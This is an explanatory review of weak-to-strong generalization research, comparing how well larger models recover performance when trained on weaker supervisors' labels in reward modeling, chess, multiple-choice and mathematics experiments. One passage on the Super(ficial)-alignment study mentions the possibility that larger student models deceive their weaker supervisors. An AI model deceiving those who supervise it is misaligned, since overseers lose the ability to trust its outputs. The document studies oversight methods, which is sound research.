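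The mathematics results may also differ from the chess results for a simpler reason. In the mathematics experiment, direct training from the smallest model kept working as the student grew, so intermediate steps had no levelling off to fix.

Other results are mixed. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that placing one intermediate model between a weak supervisor and Mistral-7B improved the final model's performance.

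*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used a weak model to teach GPT-4o-mini a style of answering, with GPT-3.5-turbo as an intermediate step. This step reduced the loss of accuracy somewhat, but GPT-4o-mini still became considerably less accurate. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues (2026) found that training open models through a chain of intermediate models worked slightly better than training them directly.

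### Whether the chess trend has been replicated

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) describes the same chess results in almost the same words. It reports that PGR is high for small gaps and falls as the student grows, and that bootstrapping keeps accuracy rising. These results would strongly support the 2023 findings if they came from new experiments.

The paper doesn't document such experiments well enough to count as a replication. It gives no chess scores for individual pairs of supervisor and student, and several of its figures for other tasks are identical to those from 2023. The set-up is also hard to reconcile with outsiders' access to OpenAI's models. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama write that they used GPT-4-family models through OpenAI's public interface and replaced each model's final layer. Replacing a layer requires access to the model's weights, and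 *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* reports that its researchers could not get that access for OpenAI's models.

Independent evidence on chess must come from models that outsiders can train. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested such models on Lichess puzzles and published every student's score.

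## Reward modeling: recovery stays low at every student size

Reward modeling is the closest of the three tasks in the 2023 experiments to how companies train chat assistants. A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write responses that score highly. Burns and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels and measured how often the models' choices matched people's, but did not do the reinforcement learning. Students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap, and larger students did not clearly recover more than small ones.

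### How a reward model compares two responses

A reward model reads a conversation d, which ends with a message from the user, and one candidate response c. Its output is a single number, the score r(d, c). To compare two responses, the researchers run the model once on each and convert the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(c₂ is preferred) = σ(r(d, c₂) − r(d, c₁)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

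The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the second response scores 1.5 and the first 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters.

The supervisor's probability serves as the soft label. Suppose the student scores the second response 2 points higher than the first, which gives the second a probability of 88%, and the supervisor gives it 55%. Training then shrinks the difference towards 0.2, where the student's probability would also be 55%. If the supervisor instead gives it 45%, training pulls the difference towards −0.2, and the student would end up choosing the first response.

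Random guessing is right half the time, as on the language tasks. But the labels treated as correct here are human raters' choices, and raters may disagree about the same pair. Even an excellent reward model therefore can't match every label, which limits how high the ceiling can be.

### The 2023 results

The data came from several private datasets that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each conversation had at least two candidate responses, and raters had compared them in pairs. The supervisor trained on half of the comparisons and produced soft labels for the other half. Students trained on those labels for one epoch, in batches of 220, without early stopping.

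With naive finetuning, PGR in reward modeling almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student had only a little more pretraining compute than the supervisor. On chess, pairs that close in size sometimes recovered more than 40%. A wide gap between student and supervisor therefore doesn't fully explain the low recovery in reward modeling.

Accuracy can still improve when PGR is flat, but very little when PGR is this low. At a constant PGR of 10%, the student gains a tenth of a point for each point that its ceiling rises. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling rises from 65% to 75% as the student grows, the student's accuracy rises from 60.5% to 61.5%.

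The methods that helped on the other tasks didn't help here. Bootstrapping brought no improvement, and according to OpenAI's summary of the work, the confidence loss did not work on ChatGPT's preference data. The confidence loss should in principle suit a binary choice between responses. But it relies on the student's own answers, and perhaps the students could not clearly tell which response people would prefer.

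The reward modeling sweep may also cover a narrower range of student sizes than the language and chess sweeps. In their main comparison of the three tasks, Burns and colleagues use GPT-4 as the student for language and chess, but a GPT-3.5-level model for reward modeling.

### Overfitting within a single pass

The researchers tracked the students' accuracy on human preferences during training. Accuracy typically rose until the end when student and supervisor were close in size. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first but started to fall well before the student had gone through the data once.

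These students saw each comparison only once, so this overfitting differs from the usual kind, in which a model memorises examples it sees repeatedly. A student can instead learn a pattern in its supervisor's errors. If the supervisor tends to favour long responses, for example, the student can pick up that preference from the first few thousand labels and apply it to responses it has never seen.

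Stopping each student at its best point typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, which is large relative to 10% but still leaves most of the gap unrecovered. As on the language tasks, overfitting mainly affects the largest students in a sweep, so the flat curve might rise slightly with ideal stopping.

### Finetuning on the responses without the preferences

Burns and colleagues suspected that weak labels work best when the task is already salient to the student, meaning the student represents it in a form that training can easily bring out. In an older example of making something more salient, a language model trained on unlabeled online reviews learned to represent clearly whether a review was positive or negative.

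The researchers tried the same approach on the ChatGPT data. Before training on weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of all the conversations and responses, as in pretraining, a step the researchers call generative finetuning. This step didn't use the raters' choices and included the responses they had ranked worst, so it gave the student no direct information about which responses people preferred.

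Generative finetuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling models also improved with the same finetuning, and the PGR figures use these higher ceilings.

Some of that increase could be a side effect of the formula, because the supervisor did not get the generative finetuning. If the student starts 1 point above the supervisor and the ceiling is 10 points above the supervisor, PGR is 10%. If generative finetuning then adds 1 point to both the student and the ceiling, PGR rises to 2/11, or 18%, although the student makes no better use of the weak labels. PGR still improved when Burns and colleagues also gave the supervisors generative finetuning, so this side effect can't be the whole explanation.

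Generative finetuning and ideal stopping together raised PGR to about 30% to 40%. The researchers describe this as competitive with the language and chess results. The comparison favors reward modeling, because ideal stopping requires correct labels and would also have raised PGR on the language tasks.

The improvement suggests that the students' knowledge of what people prefer was present but hard to bring out. This may be because pretraining text contains many science questions with answers, but far fewer pairs of assistant responses to the same request with a sign of which one a reader preferred. A pretrained model may have to work out what kind of judgment the labels reflect, and a weak supervisor's labels are a poor guide.

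But generative finetuning could also have taught the students something new. Some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, and learning to predict them could teach a model what a good response looks like. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting responses only from weaker models to rule it out. They don't report linear probes for reward modeling, though on the language tasks such probes gave more direct evidence of what the students already represented.

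### Six open preference datasets

Outside researchers have to use public preference datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six of them, three about how helpful a response is and three about how harmless it is. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion supervised a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. The students trained on soft labels for three passes, using LoRA.

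The table shows accuracy with naive finetuning, averaged over three training runs. Each model was tested on new examples from the dataset it had trained on.

| Dataset | Llama supervisor | Llama student | Llama ceiling | Qwen supervisor | Qwen student | Qwen ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 75.74 | 79.34 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 79.23 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 69.47 | 72.60 | 72.64 | 71.05 | 71.50 | 71.31 |
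| UltraFeedback | 74.94 | 76.68 | 77.31 | 76.97 | 76.56 | 77.43 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 70.02 | 73.11 | 72.54 | 71.80 | 73.28 | 72.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92 | 90.83 | 89.28 | 87.97 | 88.79 | 88.05 |
| RAIL | 89.21 | 90.24 | 91.06 | 89.31 | 88.80 | 91.98 |

Most of the gaps are too small for PGR to be useful. The extreme case is Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the ceiling is only 0.08 points above the supervisor, a difference of one comparison in a test set of 1,222. With the confidence loss, the student scored 89.20%, which is 1.23 points, or about 15 comparisons, above the supervisor and gives a PGR of 1537.5%.

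On Anthropic Helpful, Qwen's gap is 0.26 points, or about six comparisons. Le and colleagues also tried SEAM, a method in which the large model writes out reasons and the small one uses them to choose a label. The student finished 3.42 points below its supervisor, for a PGR of −1315.4%. The loss is real, but the PGR is not a useful measure of its size because the gap it is divided by is so small.

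Averaging the accuracies first avoids this problem. Across the six datasets, the Llama students gained 2.6 points over their supervisors, out of a possible 3.1. The Qwen students scored 0.2 points below their supervisors, although their ceilings were 1.3 points above. Weak supervision therefore worked well for Llama but not for Qwen, at least on test data like the data the models had trained on.

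Le and colleagues also tested every model on the other two datasets in its category. The gaps are wider there, which makes the averages more trustworthy. Across the 24 combinations, models trained on correct labels beat the supervisors by an average of 3.6 points. The weakly trained students beat the supervisors by 2.4 points, recovering about two thirds of the gap. The Qwen students did roughly as well as the Llama ones.

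The paper emphasises how badly the students transfer to new datasets. On average, they scored 6.4 points lower than a large model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. But about 5.2 of those points would remain if the students had trained on correct labels from their own datasets, so weak supervision accounts for only about 1.2.

These students recovered far more than the 10% that Burns and colleagues found on ChatGPT's data. The similar sizes of student and supervisor can't fully explain this, because PGR on ChatGPT's data was low for similarly sized pairs too. One possible reason is that Burns and colleagues began with models that had only been pretrained, while the Llama models had already been trained as chat assistants. The Llama models had seen many examples of good responses, which may have had the same effect as generative finetuning. The data could also matter. UltraFeedback's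 labels, for example, come from GPT-4's ratings, which may be more consistent than the choices of many different people.

Two other results from 2023 partly replicate on the open data. The confidence loss beat naive finetuning in only six of the 12 cases in the table, so it again brought no reliable benefit. On HelpSteer3, early stopping raised the Llama student's gain from 1.7 points to 2.5 but widened the Qwen student's shortfall against its supervisor from 3.1 points to 3.8.

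Penalising the student when its internal activations drifted from those of the original model worked better. On HelpSteer3 this raised the Llama student's gain to 3.6 points and turned the Qwen student's loss into a gain of 0.3. The result fits the idea that weak labels can damage useful representations a model already has. Linear probes on the Llama students are also consistent with this idea, as a probe trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels reached 75.2% with the penalty and 71.1% without it.

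Unlike on the language tasks, the probe was less accurate than the student's own answers. After naive finetuning, the Llama student scored 75.7%, more than four points above the probe. This experiment provides no evidence that the student contained more information about people's preferences than its answers showed.

With only one student size per family, none of these results can show whether recovery changes as the student grows.

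### Whether larger models are better at predicting preferences

PGR also depends on how fast the ceiling rises. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how preference models improve with size when they train on people's choices. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other datasets.

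In objective test sets, one response in each pair is verifiably correct, such as working code or the right answer to a mathematics problem. The largest model kept improving on all six sets as it saw more training data. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest model did not improve on any.

Subjective test sets, where the label is someone's opinion, showed no clear trend. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models performed about equally well, the smallest model differed noticeably from both, and more training didn't help.

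Style was part of the reason, because some of the test labels favoured long, heavily formatted responses and larger models relied less on length and formatting. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective test sets and slightly worse on the third, which GPT-4 had labelled. The adjustment did not explain why more training data failed to help.

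The same researchers finetuned the original Qwen2.5 models on three ordinary preference datasets, without the Stack Exchange training. After adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter models were only 1.4 to 2.0 points better than the 7-billion-parameter models at predicting people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. On knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, they were about 7 to 11 points better at picking the correct response. On the other objective test sets, they ranged from about 2 points worse to about 11 points better.

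None of these models were trained on weak labels, so the results measure the ceiling, not PGR. If a tenfold increase in size adds only a point or two to the ceiling, a larger student has little more to gain than a small one. This could help explain why PGR is flat in reward modeling, but not why it is low, because a student could still recover most of a small gap, as the Llama students did.

The findings on style may explain the low recovery. Early in training, the Stack Exchange models chose correctly about 82% of the time when people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Most of the later improvement was on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. Smaller models also depended more on length. A weak reward model may therefore make many of its errors by favouring long responses, and a student can easily copy a rule that simple.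 This is a guess about the ChatGPT data, because Burns and colleagues didn't publish a similar analysis.

### Open experiments with several student sizes

Some open reward-modeling experiments keep the supervisor fixed and vary the student's size, although they were not designed to measure how PGR changes with size. *Super(ficial)-alignment* covers the widest range. It uses GPT-2-Base, the smallest GPT-2 model, to supervise the three larger GPT-2 models and two OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. All the models were trained on CAI-Harmless, a public dataset that compares more and less harmful responses, with 4,000 comparisons for training the supervisor, 4,000 for training the students and 4,000 for testing.

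Most students trained only on their supervisor's harmlessness labels beat the supervisor. The paper measures accuracy instead of PGR. It also examines the comparisons that students got wrong and their ceiling models got right. For larger students, more of these were comparisons where the ceiling model was at least 75% confident and the supervisor was not. The paper raises the possibility that larger students deceive their supervisors, but acknowledges a simpler explanation: a larger model knows more, so more of the supervisor's bad labels are about things it knows. Something similar may happen with hard chess puzzles.

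*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same dataset with four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) trains the four GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless and a second dataset, HH-RLHF, mainly to compare loss functions. In each family, the smallest model can supervise three larger students.

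These sweeps are a weak test of the 2023 result. The largest GPT-2 model has only about 12 times as many parameters as the smallest, whereas OpenAI's models spanned seven orders of magnitude in compute. The OPT models extend the range, but they come from a different developer, so they differ in more than size. With 4,000 test comparisons, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is enough to hide a moderate trend if the gaps are as small as most of those that Le and colleagues found.

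## One 2026 study of several tasks with open models

Most experiments with open models cover one task or one student size, so they can't show whether the direction of a PGR curve depends on the task or on the models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested the same two model families on multiple-choice questions and chess puzzles, with students of up to 14 billion parameters. They mainly wanted to test a way of filtering out bad labels, but they also published every student's score under naive finetuning. At face value, PGR falls with student size in one family and rises in the other on both tasks.

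### The models and the two tasks

The first family is OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, with students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The second is Qwen3, from Alibaba, with students of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion. The smallest model in each family supervises all the students, including a fresh copy of itself. All the models start out pretrained but not trained as chat assistants, and the students learn from hard labels using LoRA.

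The multiple-choice questions come from five public datasets: OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, SciQ and SocialIQA. The supervisor is not trained on them. It picks the option it assigns the highest probability, and these picks are the weak labels. For each dataset, the researchers counted how many training questions the supervisor got right and trained every student on that number of questions, up to 2,000. Naive finetuning uses a random sample of questions with weak labels. The ceiling models are trained on the same number of questions with correct answers.

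For chess, the pretrained models couldn't act as supervisors because they often failed to write a valid move. The researchers therefore finetuned each supervisor briefly on 10,000 Lichess puzzles with correct answers. After finetuning, the OLMo2 supervisor solved 28.5% of the test puzzles and the Qwen3 supervisor solved 6.9%. Each student then trained for one pass over 50,000 other puzzles.

The chess prompt lists every piece and its square, whereas Burns and colleagues gave their models the moves played so far. The model writes one move, which counts as correct if it matches the puzzle's answer. The researchers tested each model with three settings for how randomly it picks words and reported the best score, which slightly inflates every model's result.

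### Recovery in the two families

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report recovery over the untrained student rather than PGR, so the PGR values in the next two tables are new calculations from their published accuracies. The last column is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over the supervisor.

On chess, with supervisors at 28.5% (OLMo2) and 6.9% (Qwen3):

| Student | Score after weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
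|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7 | 37.7 | 6.2 / 9.2 = 67% |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 52.9 | 8.5 / 24.4 = 35% |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 54.5 | 9.8 / 26.0 = 38% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6 | 14.9 | 3.7 / 8.0 = 46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 15.2 / 16.1 = 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 36.3 | 20.1 / 29.4 = 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 37.0 | 26.8 / 30.1 = 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 39.9 | 31.2 / 33.0 = 95% |

On multiple choice, averaged over the five datasets, with supervisors at 43.1% (OLMo2) and 52.6% (Qwen3):

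| Student | Score after weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 49.0 | 49.6 | 5.9 / 6.5 = 91% |
| OLMo2-7B | 69.3 | 73.8 | 26.2 / 30.7 = 85% |
| OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 81.2 | 31.6 / 38.1 = 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2 | 61.9 | 6.6 / 9.3 = 71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0 | 74.8 | 21.4 / 22.2 = 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 80.6 | 25.9 / 28.0 = 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 85.2 | 31.2 / 32.6 = 96% |
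| Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 87.0 | 33.4 / 34.4 = 97% |

From the smallest student to the largest, PGR falls for OLMo2 on both tasks and rises for Qwen3 on both, so the model family predicts the direction better than the task does. Qwen3's rise on chess is evidence against the idea, which the 2023 results might suggest, that chess itself makes recovery fall.

No student in either table got worse as it grew. OLMo2's chess accuracy rose from 34.7% to 38.3%, but its PGR roughly halved because the ceiling rose by 17 points.

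### How much rests on a few scores

Much of the contrast between the families comes from the smallest students, which are the same size as their supervisors. In the 2023 design, such a student would have almost no gap to recover. Here there is a gap because the supervisor had less training than the ceiling model, with none on multiple choice and a fifth as many puzzles on chess. Results for same-size students therefore mainly show the effect of further training, without the advantage of a larger pretrained model.

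Without the same-size students, the trends mostly disappear. OLMo2 has only two students left, with PGRs of 35% and 38% on chess and 85% and 83% on multiple choice. Qwen3's PGR stays between 93% and 97% on multiple choice. On chess, it starts at 94%, dips to 68% for the 4-billion-parameter student, and ends at 95%.

That dip may be due to chance in one training run. When the researchers trained the same model on the labels its supervisor was most confident about, it scored 36.9% instead of 27.0%, slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter model. With labels chosen this way, PGR for the five Qwen3 students would be 58%, 100%, 102%, 98% and 93%, falling beyond 4 billion parameters.

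The decline for OLMo2 on multiple choice comes entirely from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. OLMo2-13B scored 65.4% on it before training and 54.2% after training on weak labels, while its ceiling was 80.0%. That's a loss of 56 correct answers on a test of 500 questions, too many to be due to chance. The three OLMo2 students have average PGRs of 93%, 92% and 95% on the other four datasets.

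It isn't clear why training on OpenBookQA hurt the student so much. The supervisor scored 33.4% on both OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, but the same student improved from 70.2% to 72.6% on ARC-Challenge. OpenBookQA has a much larger training set, so the student probably saw more wrong labels. Those wrong labels seem to be the cause, since a student trained on carefully filtered labels reached 78.8%.

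On chess, low ceilings explain much of the larger Qwen3 students' high PGR. Trained on correct moves, Qwen3-14B solved only 39.9% of the puzzles, while OLMo2-7B, with half the parameters, solved 52.9%. After training on weak labels, Qwen3-14B and OLMo2-13B solved 38.1% and 38.3%, but their PGRs are 95% and 38%. With OLMo2-13B's ceiling of 54.5%, Qwen3-14B's PGR would be 66%.

The Qwen3 ceilings are also below what these models can reach. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.7% after 25,000 correct puzzles but 36.3% after 50,000. That drop is too large to be just luck in the choice of test puzzles. The scores that Uzunoğlu and colleagues print to four decimal places all fit a test set of 14,573 puzzles, which would give each score a standard error of about 0.4 points. Either the extra puzzles lowered performance or results vary by a couple of points between training runs.

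Some students trained on filtered weak labels also beat their ceilings, by as much as 8 points for Qwen3-14B. If we use the best chess score published for each Qwen3 size as its ceiling, PGR becomes 43%, 74%, 63%, 81% and 76%. It still rises from the smallest student to the largest, but most of the increase comes between the two smallest.

The study is good evidence that recovery on chess doesn't have to fall as the student grows. It is weaker evidence that whether recovery rises or falls is a fixed property of a model family, because that claim relies on two students of the same size and one unusual dataset.

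### What each ratio counts as recovery

The two recovery ratios give very different pictures of OLMo2-13B on multiple choice. Its supervisor scores 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8%, the student after weak labels 74.7% and the ceiling model 81.2%:

PGR = (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 31.6 / 38.1 = 83%

Recovery over the untrained student = (74.7 − 73.8) / (81.2 − 73.8) = 0.9 / 7.4 = 12%

In both cases the student ends 6.5 points below its ceiling. That shortfall is a small part of the 38.1-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, but most of the 7.4 points that training on correct labels would have added to the student. Without this training, the student would still have a PGR of 81%.

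The choice also affects the trend:

| Student | PGR | Recovery over the untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 91% | 91% |
| OLMo2-7B | 85% | 48% |
| OLMo2-13B | 83% | 12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 87% |

The two ratios agree for the smallest students because the untrained student and the supervisor are the same model. For OLMo2, PGR falls by 8 points as the student grows, while recovery over the untrained student falls by almost 80. OpenBookQA again accounts for much of this. Without it, PGR stays level, but recovery over the untrained student still falls after the first student, from 93% to 68% and then 70%.

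For Qwen3, both ratios rise overall, but PGR overstates how useful the weak labels were. On these multiple-choice questions, the student already had much of the performance included in PGR before training. Qwen3-14B would have had a PGR of 78% with no training.

### Whether the chess students learned chess

Uzunoğlu and colleagues give every untrained model a score of 0.0% on chess, so the untrained student is not a helpful starting point for these results. Recovery over the untrained student is then the student's score divided by its ceiling. That ratio is 92%, 70% and 70% for OLMo2 and between 71% and 96% for Qwen3.

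A model could know some chess and still score zero here, because pretrained models continue text and may not treat a list of pieces as a request for a move. The unfinished game records used in 2023 were a more natural cue for a move.

A supervisor with 6.9% accuracy produced a Qwen3-14B student with 38.1% accuracy. About 93% of the student's training labels were wrong, yet replacing them all with correct moves would have added less than two points. One explanation is that the student could already find many of the correct moves, and training mostly taught it to answer in the right form, which it could learn from any set of plausible moves.

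The researchers' test of different amounts of training data supports this. They trained two Qwen3 students on correct labels only:

| Correct puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 5,000 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| 25,000 | 23.8% | 38.7% |
| 50,000 | 23.0% | 36.3% |

If the supervisor was about as accurate on the training puzzles as on the test, its 50,000 weak labels included roughly 3,450 correct moves. Students trained on all 50,000 scored 22.1% and 27.0%. Students trained on 5,000 correct moves alone, more than the weak labels contained, scored only 1.7% and 4.0%. The roughly 46,550 wrong labels must therefore have helped. Students could have learned from them how to write a move, how to read the list of pieces, or which moves are legal.

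Longer training may explain part of the effect. The students trained in batches of 128, so 5,000 puzzles gave about 39 model updates and 50,000 gave about 390. Repeating the 5,000 correct puzzles ten times would show how much of the difference comes from training length.

It is less clear that the models knew enough chess beforehand. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model on Lichess puzzles, mostly with reinforcement learning. All three levelled off after solving 25% to 30% of puzzles, even with the legal moves listed in the prompt. The team then tested what such models knew without chess training. Given a position and up to five moves, none could write down the resulting position. When asked which of two moves was better, the pretrained models scored below 50% and the versions trained to follow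 instructions scored between 52% and 54%, all close to chance. Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models had seen too little chess in pretraining.

Those tests may understate what the models knew, because they gave the positions in FEN, a compact one-line code. Qwen3-8B could follow a move across the board reasonably well when it could read the board. On a similar exercise in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), it scored 47.4% when the position was a diagram made of text characters and 3.9% when it was in FEN.

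Finding the best move was much harder for it in either form. Kim and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Olmo-3-7B chose the best move in 0% to 4% of positions before training and in only 17% to 21% after training on 100,000 correct examples. These positions were not puzzles, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, but they suggest that the low Qwen3 ceilings are not limited to one study.

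A student can also beat its supervisor by averaging out the supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor finds the right move 7% of the time and otherwise picks at random among 29 others. Each wrong move then comes up about 3% of the time, so the right move is still the most common single move. A student that learned these frequencies and always gave the most likely move would be right every time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that this works for a single expert whose mistakes are random. They also trained small models on Lichess games between players rated below 1000. The models played at a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most likely move.

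This probably explains only part of the Qwen3 result. The human games came from many players, who make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared when the data was less varied. A single 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor is likely to repeat the same kinds of mistake, which averaging doesn't remove.

Training a student on random legal moves would help distinguish these explanations, because such labels have the right form but contain no information about which move is best. If Qwen3-14B still scored close to 38%, its PGR of 95% would be very little evidence of learning from a weak supervisor.

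Label quality clearly mattered for OLMo2. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter students scored about 16 points higher when trained on correct moves than when trained on weak labels, so they learned more than the form of the answer. Their results are the closest in the study to those of the 2023 chess experiment.

### Mathematics, with reinforcement learning

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models on competition mathematics. The student writes several solutions to each problem and earns a reward for those whose final answer matches the label. It has no access to the supervisor's reasoning, so it can't imitate it.

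The problems came from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and each student trained on a few hundred of them. The test was the AIME, an American competition for high-school students, with problems from 1983 to 2024. In this table too, the PGR values are new calculations:

| Supervisor (score) | Student | Untrained | After weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) | Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.9 | 82% |
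| Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B (10.9) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B (18.9) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 28.4 | 83% |

The first two rows have the same supervisor. PGR rises from 82% to 94% as the student doubles in size, and recovery over the untrained student rises from 73% to 84%. The direction is the same for Qwen3 on the other tasks, but two students are too few to establish a trend.

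The naive baseline also benefited from correct answers. The researchers used them to measure how often the model got each difficulty level right, and chose the mix of easy and hard problems accordingly. A purely random sample would probably have contained more wrong labels.

The supervisor made little difference. Qwen3-8B ended between 26.0% and 27.2% whether its labels came from a much smaller model, a somewhat smaller one or itself. Other researchers have seen Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random or wrong. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports large gains for Qwen3-8B from rewarding incorrect answers, and none for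 a Llama or an OLMo2 model of similar size.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems and that almost any reinforcement learning brings out the memorised answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. Most of the AIME problems had also been public for years, so the same could have happened with them. Other researchers attribute the gains to a quirk of the training algorithm, or to strong models being less sensitive to bad rewards. Whichever is right, a high PGR for Qwen3 in mathematics may not be due to the supervisor at all.

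Uzunoğlu and colleagues were aware of the problem and repeated the experiment with a different pair of models. Gemma 3 1B, which scored 43.5% on MATH-500, supervised Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 45.8% before training. After naive training on 500 problems, the student dropped to 43.0%, although correct labels would have taken it to 51.7%. The PGR was −7%, and the recovery measured from the untrained student's score was −47%. The drop is only about 14 questions out of 500, but the student showed nothing like the gains for Qwen3. This experiment differed from the Qwen3 ones in several other ways, including the training problems and the test, so the model family may not be the only reason for the different result.

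### Filtering labels by trust

The method that the study set out to test is called trust filtering. It relies on the finding that a model's internal activations often indicate whether its answer is right, even when the answer is wrong. It works in four steps:

1. The supervisor answers questions whose correct answers are known.
2. A small neural network, the trust function, learns to predict from the supervisor's activations whether each answer is right.
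3. The supervisor labels new questions, and the trust function gives each label a score between 0 and 1.
4. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

On chess, about 95% of the Qwen3 labels that passed the filter were correct, although the supervisor was right only 6.9% of the time. To collect 50,000 such labels, the researchers would have needed roughly 700,000 puzzles or more. They also trained the trust function on Lichess puzzles with correct answers, which would not exist for a task that people can't judge. For multiple choice, they trained it on a different dataset, MMLU, so they didn't need correct answers to the target questions.

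Filtering brought almost every student up to its ceiling on multiple choice. It did the same for Qwen3 on chess, where PGR ranged from 97% to 115%. But it left the decline for OLMo2 on chess in place:

| Student | Naive | Filtered | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7 | 37.4 | 37.7 | 67% | 97% |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 35% | 52% |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 38% | 50% |

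A likely reason the larger students fell so far short is that the filter kept mostly easy puzzles. In the 2023 experiments, training on easy puzzles did little to improve play on hard ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues confirmed the shift towards easy puzzles for the Qwen3 supervisor, whose filtered puzzles had lower ratings than a random sample. Wrong labels can't be the main reason, since 93% of the filtered OLMo2 labels were correct.

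Easy puzzles hurt only the larger students. The researchers also trained Qwen3 students on unfiltered labels for an equally easy set of puzzles. Compared with a random sample, this improved the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter students by about 2.7 points each and worsened the 8- and 14-billion-parameter ones by 1.0 and 2.2 points. Easier material therefore flattens the PGR curve.

That doesn't explain how filtering took Qwen3-14B to 44.1%, four points above its ceiling. Few of the filtered labels were wrong, and some of those seem to have been good moves despite not matching the puzzle's official answer. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, often rated them above the official answer. When the researchers replaced them with the official answers, the student still scored 43.6%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles.

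### Chains of students

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried bootstrapping on chess, training the Qwen3 models in a chain. It started with the 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor and went through every size up to 14 billion:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, naive | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, naive | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Direct, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
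| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

Without filtering, the chain added 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter student and a point or less for the larger two. The chain's PGRs were 79%, 91% and 97%, compared with 68%, 89% and 95% for direct training. The larger students were already close to their ceilings, so intermediate steps could recover little more. A chain of OLMo2 models would be a better test, because direct training of those models levelled off well below the ceiling, but the researchers ran the chain only on Qwen3.

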